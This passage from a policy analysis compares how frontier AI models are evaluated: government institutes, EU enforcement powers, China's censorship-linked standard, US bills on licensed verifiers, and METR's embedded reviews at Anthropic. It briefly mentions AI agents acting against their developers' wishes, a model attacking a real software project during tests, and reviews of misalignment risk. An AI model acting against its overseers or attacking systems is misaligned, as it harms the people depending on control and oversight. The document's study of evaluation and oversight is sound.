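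For material that has to stay secret, the government could ask outside experts with security clearances to repeat some of the tests and say publicly whether they agreed with the results. Their approval would mean little unless they were free to disagree in public, and private evaluators have already had disputes with developers over that freedom. Technology might also one day let an outsider verify a score without seeing the questions or the model. According to NIST's news list, CAISI has a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops ways to analyse data without handing it over.

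Legislators are another possible audience. In August, senators asked the administration for an unclassified reply to their *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026) within 30 days, "with a classified annex if necessary". The same format would work for test results. Congress could compare the public part with the secret one and object if the public part was misleading. However, its members couldn't reveal the secret evidence, so customers would still have to take somebody else's word for it, and a committee controlled by the president's party might not want to embarrass him.

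The most useful protection against selective publication is to decide what to publish before knowing the result. CAISI already chooses its tests in advance. It could also commit to publishing the same kind of report on every leading model, Chinese or American, within, say, 60 days of the model's public release. Much of the work for a first report on an American model is already done, because CAISI ran its safeguard tests on the public versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as a comparison for GLM-5.2.

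## Binding rules and independent evaluators

Even if CAISI published a full report on every leading model, a developer could still withhold an unreleased model from the testers or ignore their findings. A law could prohibit both. But it wouldn't stop officials from wanting a particular result, and it would give those who do more power over developers, who could no longer decline a biased test.

Private evaluators have no trade policy to promote and aren't fighting the developer in court. But they can't require the developer to give them a model, and they often depend on the developer for money as well as access.

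### Compulsory assessment in China

Since August 2023, Chinese regulations have required companies to carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. In practice, this covers most chatbots. Models that a company uses only internally are exempt.

An official technical standard, first issued in 2024, sets numerical requirements for the assessment. The company, or a firm it hires, must ask the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

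China has published a test method and a passing threshold, which neither the US nor the UK has done. The measurement is also fairly precise: with 1,000 questions, the margin of error on a score of 90% is about two percentage points, whereas UK AISI's ten attempts on a practice network left a range of almost 60 points. But the first group of risks in the Chinese standard covers violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to subvert state power. To get approval, a developer has to censor its model, and a high score partly reflects how well it has done so.

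China makes assessment compulsory, sets a precise standard and can block a product, but its assessment is not neutral. The standard also covers discrimination, which many neutral testers would include, but legal force makes developers meet the government's test whatever its purpose. A Western law needn't turn out the same way, since American or European developers could challenge a political demand in independent courts.

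### The European Union's powers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its strictest duties for general-purpose AI on developers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 calculations (ten trillion trillion). These developers must evaluate their models, including by attacking them, and reduce the risks. So developers still do most of the testing, but the European Commission can check it.

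The Commission can demand documents and information. If these aren't enough to judge whether the company is complying, or if officials want to investigate a systemic risk, they can evaluate the model themselves or appoint independent experts to do it. They can require access to the model, including its source code. They can then call on the company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

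A company that refuses to provide information, give access or take a requested measure can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. This is the same maximum as for breaking the main rules. For a company with an annual turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion.

The developers' duties took effect in August 2025, but under the Act the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. By December 2026 the Commission had held this power for only four months, too short to show how firmly it will use it. Schwab and colleagues cite a sceptic, Anton Leicht, who argues that the EU has repeatedly delayed the Act and that enforcing it against frontier developers is politically fragile.

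Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules of twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer and found that only the EU had a binding requirement for model developers to evaluate their models. Across all twenty, just 22% of the provisions were in binding law.

The Commission has less reason than the American government to protect the companies it supervises, because none of the leading ones is European. Schwab and colleagues place France's Mistral AI below the frontier, based on estimates of its computing power. But the Commission may treat the leading companies too harshly in order to help European ones catch up, or too leniently in order to avoid a trade dispute with Washington. The main protection is that a company can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. The court is less useful when the Commission is too lenient, because a company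 that escapes a fine has no reason to sue.

People outside Europe would benefit only if developers changed the model itself. Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement about how likely this is. One view is that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and give Europe more paperwork. The other is that companies that sign the EU's code of practice will follow it worldwide, because its safety measures apply to the underlying model and customising a model for each market is expensive. The second view seems more plausible when fixing a flaw requires retraining the model, and the first when a rule concerns documentation.

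### State laws and proposals in Congress

American legislators have mostly turned to independent verification organisations, non-government bodies that a public authority licenses or designates to check AI systems against set criteria. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, by Uma Kalkar and colleagues, surveyed the laws and bills as of October 2026. The most relevant ones differ in whether developers have to undergo an evaluation and in who approves the evaluator:

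| Measure | Status in October 2026 | Must developers undergo evaluation? | Who approves the evaluator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law since July 2026 | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | No authority named |
| California SB 813 | Law since September 2026 | No | The state's Government Operations Agency |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Law since May 2026 | No, it is a pilot | The state's Department of Consumer Protection |
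| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress in July 2026 | Very large frontier developers, every six months | The Commerce Department |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft of June 2026 | Frontier developers, every six months | CAISI |

Illinois requires audits for catastrophic risks and says that auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" of the developer, but it doesn't create a body to decide which auditors qualify. California will designate evaluators based on their expertise, independence and methods, but nobody has to hire them. A developer could satisfy both standards by choosing a California-designated evaluator for its Illinois audit, though neither state requires that.

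Connecticut can approve up to five verifiers, and a company that passes a verifier's evaluation can use the result as supporting evidence if someone sues it. This may persuade companies to volunteer, but it also makes a lenient verifier more valuable to a careless company. A court could reduce this problem by giving the result little weight if the verifier had tested a different version of the product.

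The two federal texts would require testing, so they address the problem of refusal better than California or Connecticut does. But the Commerce Department, or CAISI within it, would license the testers. Commerce promotes American AI abroad, and in June 2026 it restricted Fable 5 without publishing a standard. A tester afraid of losing its licence might try to anticipate the result the department wanted, even if no official influenced the test directly.

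The Great American AI Act draft has two other features that could weaken it. First, it would protect verifiers from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. They could publish unwelcome findings without fear of being sued by a developer, but they would also be protected when their work was careless. Second, it would override some state AI laws. Depending on the final wording, Congress could replace a state's binding rules with a federal system whose licensing body had a stronger interest in the result.

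Anthropic has circulated its own draft, under which the government could act only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk". Kalkar and colleagues report that the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control, and be capable of killing at least 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. This limit would protect developers from arbitrary decisions by officials. It would have made it harder for them to withdraw Fable over a narrow jailbreak, but it would also have left them unable to act when Mythos 5 attacked a real software project in UK AISI's tests without causing lasting harm.

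### Who pays the evaluator

Private evaluators usually work on a frontier model because its developer has invited or hired them. Kalkar and colleagues compare this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could try another. This gave the agencies a reason to be lenient, and investors relied on top ratings for securities that contained risky mortgages.

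Shopping around for evaluators can mislead people even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose a model has a dangerous flaw that each evaluator has a 30% chance of missing, independently of the others. A developer that has to accept one randomly assigned evaluator has a 30% chance of a clean report. If it can quietly commission five reports and publish the best, the chance that at least one is clean is 1 − 0.7^5, or 83%. The published report could be truthful about what its evaluator found, but readers would still overestimate the model's safety because they wouldn't know about the other four.

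*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends standard terms of engagement to prevent this kind of shopping. It also proposes that auditors disclose their financial relationships and that people observe a waiting period before moving between a developer and its auditor, in either direction. Similar moves have led to misconduct in accounting. In 2019 KPMG agreed to pay $50 million after it had hired staff from the American audit regulator and used confidential information about which KPMG audits the regulator planned to inspect.

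According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the private evaluator METR accepted no payment from Anthropic for its work there in the autumn of 2026, only free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data. But METR still needed Anthropic's permission to work there.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed outside evaluators in their companies, with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training process as well as its finished models. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place in large banks.

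Gyges (2026) rejected the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff, isn't truly independent and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. A bank can't revoke its supervisors' access, because that access comes from the law. Gyges also quoted METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

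It is reasonable to discount a favourable report because of the social ties, though METR disclosed them voluntarily and has publicly criticised Anthropic's work. The point about authority is harder to answer. Embedded evaluators may learn far more than a government tester who sees the model for a week, but METR would have no legal way to regain access if Anthropic ended the arrangement.

There was also a dispute over which of the evaluators' findings would become public, according to a Reuters investigation of 13 October cited by Kalkar and colleagues. Two days later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR had begun work and would publish the results of its risk assessments. The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026) reported in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six METR researchers had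 company laptops, office space and much the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic couldn't veto publication. It could require METR to remove information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and details of how its models are built, but METR could say publicly whether it thought a removal was justified.

These terms improve on the earlier arrangement for METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report, which gave Anthropic a veto over the review. METR's right to complain about a removal also gives Anthropic a reason not to abuse its remaining power.

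Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic says independent evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. A consulting firm can have a conflict of interest without owning shares, because it may hope to sell the client other services. Kalkar and colleagues recommend that verifiers sell no advice or repair work to companies they evaluate, much as American law bars financial auditors from selling certain services to the companies they audit.

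Private evaluators can sometimes gain access where the government hasn't. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered the risk that AI agents developers use internally might act against the developers' wishes. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot. It included a company that had no testing agreement with the American government, and it covered internal use, which Executive Order 14409 leaves out.

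### What METR could conclude and publish

METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic involved very different levels of access. Its 20 October review used only the internal version of Anthropic's August risk report, which argued that misalignment in Anthropic's models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. Jurkovic and colleagues thought this was probably right, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do such harm, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

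This is more useful than just agreeing that risk was low. If a model is safe because its abilities are limited, that reassurance will no longer hold as models improve, while a reliable safeguard might continue to work. Outsiders could reach that conclusion from a document, without running the model, because they were judging whether Anthropic's evidence supported its argument.

The next assessment went much deeper. According to Bot Mutiny, METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on computing power, staffing and the use of AI. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, which gives some support to Gyges's complaint about staffing.

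They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The estimate is based largely on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores on the index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as in the earlier period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4.

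Readers therefore have to decide how far to trust METR's judgment within a wide range, and much of the evidence behind it is secret. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But it wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw the same material might have reached a different conclusion.

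The October review, by contrast, had no redactions. Deeper access gave METR better evidence, but METR could publish a smaller share of it. This trade-off will probably recur, because the confidential information that makes inside access valuable is often what a company most wants to protect.

METR's contract let it disclose that Anthropic had removed material and say whether METR's findings depended on that material. Outsiders might never learn that CAISI had held something back, so in this respect the private evaluator's contract gave the public more protection than the government's known practice does.

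In a companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR could only publish this disagreement, whereas a government with binding powers could have treated it as grounds for further testing.

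METR has had some influence without such powers. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's February report, in which Anthropic had argued that the risk of models such as Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was low. METR found that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion. It then issued an updated review that anticipated changes to Anthropic's report, with an appendix comparing the two versions of the review. This is a public example of an outside review apparently leading a developer to correct its reasoning, though the result is modest because a company can improve its report without making a model any safer.

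In a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, METR researcher Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should produce and publish as much evidence as possible and let other scientists interpret it. She thinks the study of loss of control is too immature for auditors simply to verify companies' claims, because the claims are too vague to prove or disprove. Publishing the evidence would also let outsiders judge the evaluators, making it harder for companies to get away with hiring friendly ones.

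Cotra hopes publication will help rival companies learn safety methods from each other, but Anthropic redacted METR's evidence to keep rivals from learning from it. The two positions are compatible if evaluators can separate information about safeguards from information about building better models. Separating them is feasible for a monitoring system that catches misbehaving agents, but much harder for a study of what makes AI research faster, because evidence of the risk could also help a competitor.

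### Dividing the roles

One way to limit an evaluator's interest in the result is to have different bodies set the standard, run the test, pay for it and act on the finding. The Federation of American Scientists reads Executive Order 14409 as giving the first two jobs to the same official, the director of the NSA.

The Federation proposes that federally funded research and development centres assess the models. These non-profit laboratories, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, work for government agencies under long-term contracts. They already have secure buildings, staff with security clearances, and experience in AI and cybersecurity. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they wouldn't depend on fees from developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when approving cloud services that an outside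 assessor has examined.

The centres would make it more likely that someone would challenge a single official's mistake or preference, and the government could start using them without a new law. But the Federation would have the Defense Department choose them, and that department was in court with Anthropic for most of 2026. A laboratory that relies on the department for its next contract isn't independent of it, so it would help to have assessors with different sponsors. The NSA might still overrule them in secret, so they would also need a right to tell Congress when it did.

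Kalkar and colleagues suggest a pooled fund so that developers don't choose or directly pay their own evaluators. Legislators would require companies to pay fees into the fund, as American drug companies have paid for the review of their products since 1992. An administrator separate from the companies would choose a qualified evaluator for each job and pay it in stages for completing the work. The evaluator would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more faults. Part of the fund would pay for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto.

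They would also let an evaluator report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. Otherwise, a developer that can withhold information may pass because the evaluator knows too little. If the developer and the evaluator disagreed about what the evaluator needed to see, an arbitrator would make a binding decision.

The fund would work only if companies couldn't stop contributing. Meta pays for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, through an irrevocable trust that began with $130 million. Meta can't take that money back, but the board depends on the company for further funding. Frontier AI has so few large developers that one company's withdrawal could leave a voluntary fund short. A compulsory fee would prevent this, although the government would then have a say in who ran the fund. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that political and ideological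 conflicts are harder to identify and contain than financial ones.

There may also be too few qualified evaluators, and those working today often share professional circles, and sometimes views about AI risk, with the staff of the companies they examine. Randomly assigning evaluators prevents a developer from choosing a friendly one, but it doesn't help much if nearly all of them have such ties. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a non-profit body that would inspect auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, with the government approving its standards. That would catch poor work, but the body would have to draw its own experts from the same small group.

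A fixed term for the director would make a government institute less dependent on the officials around it. CAISI's leadership changed repeatedly in 2026, and a director who expects to leave within months has little reason to resist a request. But a fixed term alone wouldn't stop a president from firing the director. The head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics serves a four-year term, but President Trump fired Erika McEntarfer from that post in August 2025, hours after the bureau published weak employment figures. Congress could allow the president to remove CAISI's director only for misconduct, though the administration's lawyers have argued that such limits can be unconstitutional. Requiring the president to give Congress written reasons for a dismissal would be weaker but easier to defend.

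Testing by several states can reveal a national bias if each state runs the test itself. This has rarely happened in joint exercises so far. Adan and colleagues examined the three exercises published by the international network of AI institutes and found that the institutes that led each one also ran the models. The EU's AI Office carried out tests that others had designed. An institute that only contributes questions, as Kenya's apparently did, can't confirm the answers.

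A better arrangement would have two institutes test the same version of a model separately, agree not to see each other's results, and publish on the same day. If one government wanted to hide a bad result, it would have to persuade the other to hide it too. The protection would be weakest for the unreleased American models that matter most, because the US government can ask developers not to share them with a foreign institute, as it reportedly did with UK AISI.

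*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposed an international agency that would monitor national AI rules as the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors nuclear programmes. Countries without certified rules could not import advanced AI chips, so the agency's findings would have serious consequences. But the United States and its allies control much of the chip supply. An American administration would therefore have great influence over the penalty and might refuse to apply it to the United States. Belfield expected such institutions to take years or decades to build.

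### Comparing the arrangements

The ratings below are rough judgments about four arrangements. "Developer-paid audit" means a private evaluation that the developer commissions. METR's work at Anthropic is similar, except that METR takes no fee. "Licensed verification" means the full design, with a legal duty to take part, a compulsory fund and evaluators that the developer can't choose. No American law had created that combination by October 2026, so its ratings are predictions.

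| | Voluntary government review | Binding government review | Developer-paid audit | Licensed verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Moderate: developers have shared unreleased models, but they choose which ones and for how long | Strong: the EU can demand a model and fine a company that refuses | Moderate: evaluators may see a great deal, but the developer can end the contract | Strong: developers must share evidence, and an arbitrator settles disputes |
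| Scope | Moderate: UK AISI covers six areas, but the American order covers only cyber | Moderate: the law fixes the risks, and may add political ones as in China | Weak: the developer helps decide what the auditor examines | Moderate: the proposals cover whole companies but mostly catastrophic risks |
| Independence from the developer | Moderate: developers don't pay the testers, but the testers need the next model | Strong: developers can neither refuse nor choose the tester, though they can lobby | Weak: the developer selects and pays the auditor | Strong: a separate administrator assigns and pays the evaluator |
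| Independence from government | Weak: the testers work for governments that promote AI | Weak: the same officials have more power, with courts as the main check | Strong: officials neither hire nor license the auditor | Moderate: officials don't run the test, but they may control the licence |
| Consequence | Weak: developers often make cheap repairs but can ignore expensive advice | Strong: the government can fine a company or have a model withdrawn | Weak: the developer decides what to do, under pressure only if the result is public | Moderate: regulators, courts and insurers get solid evidence but still have to act on it |
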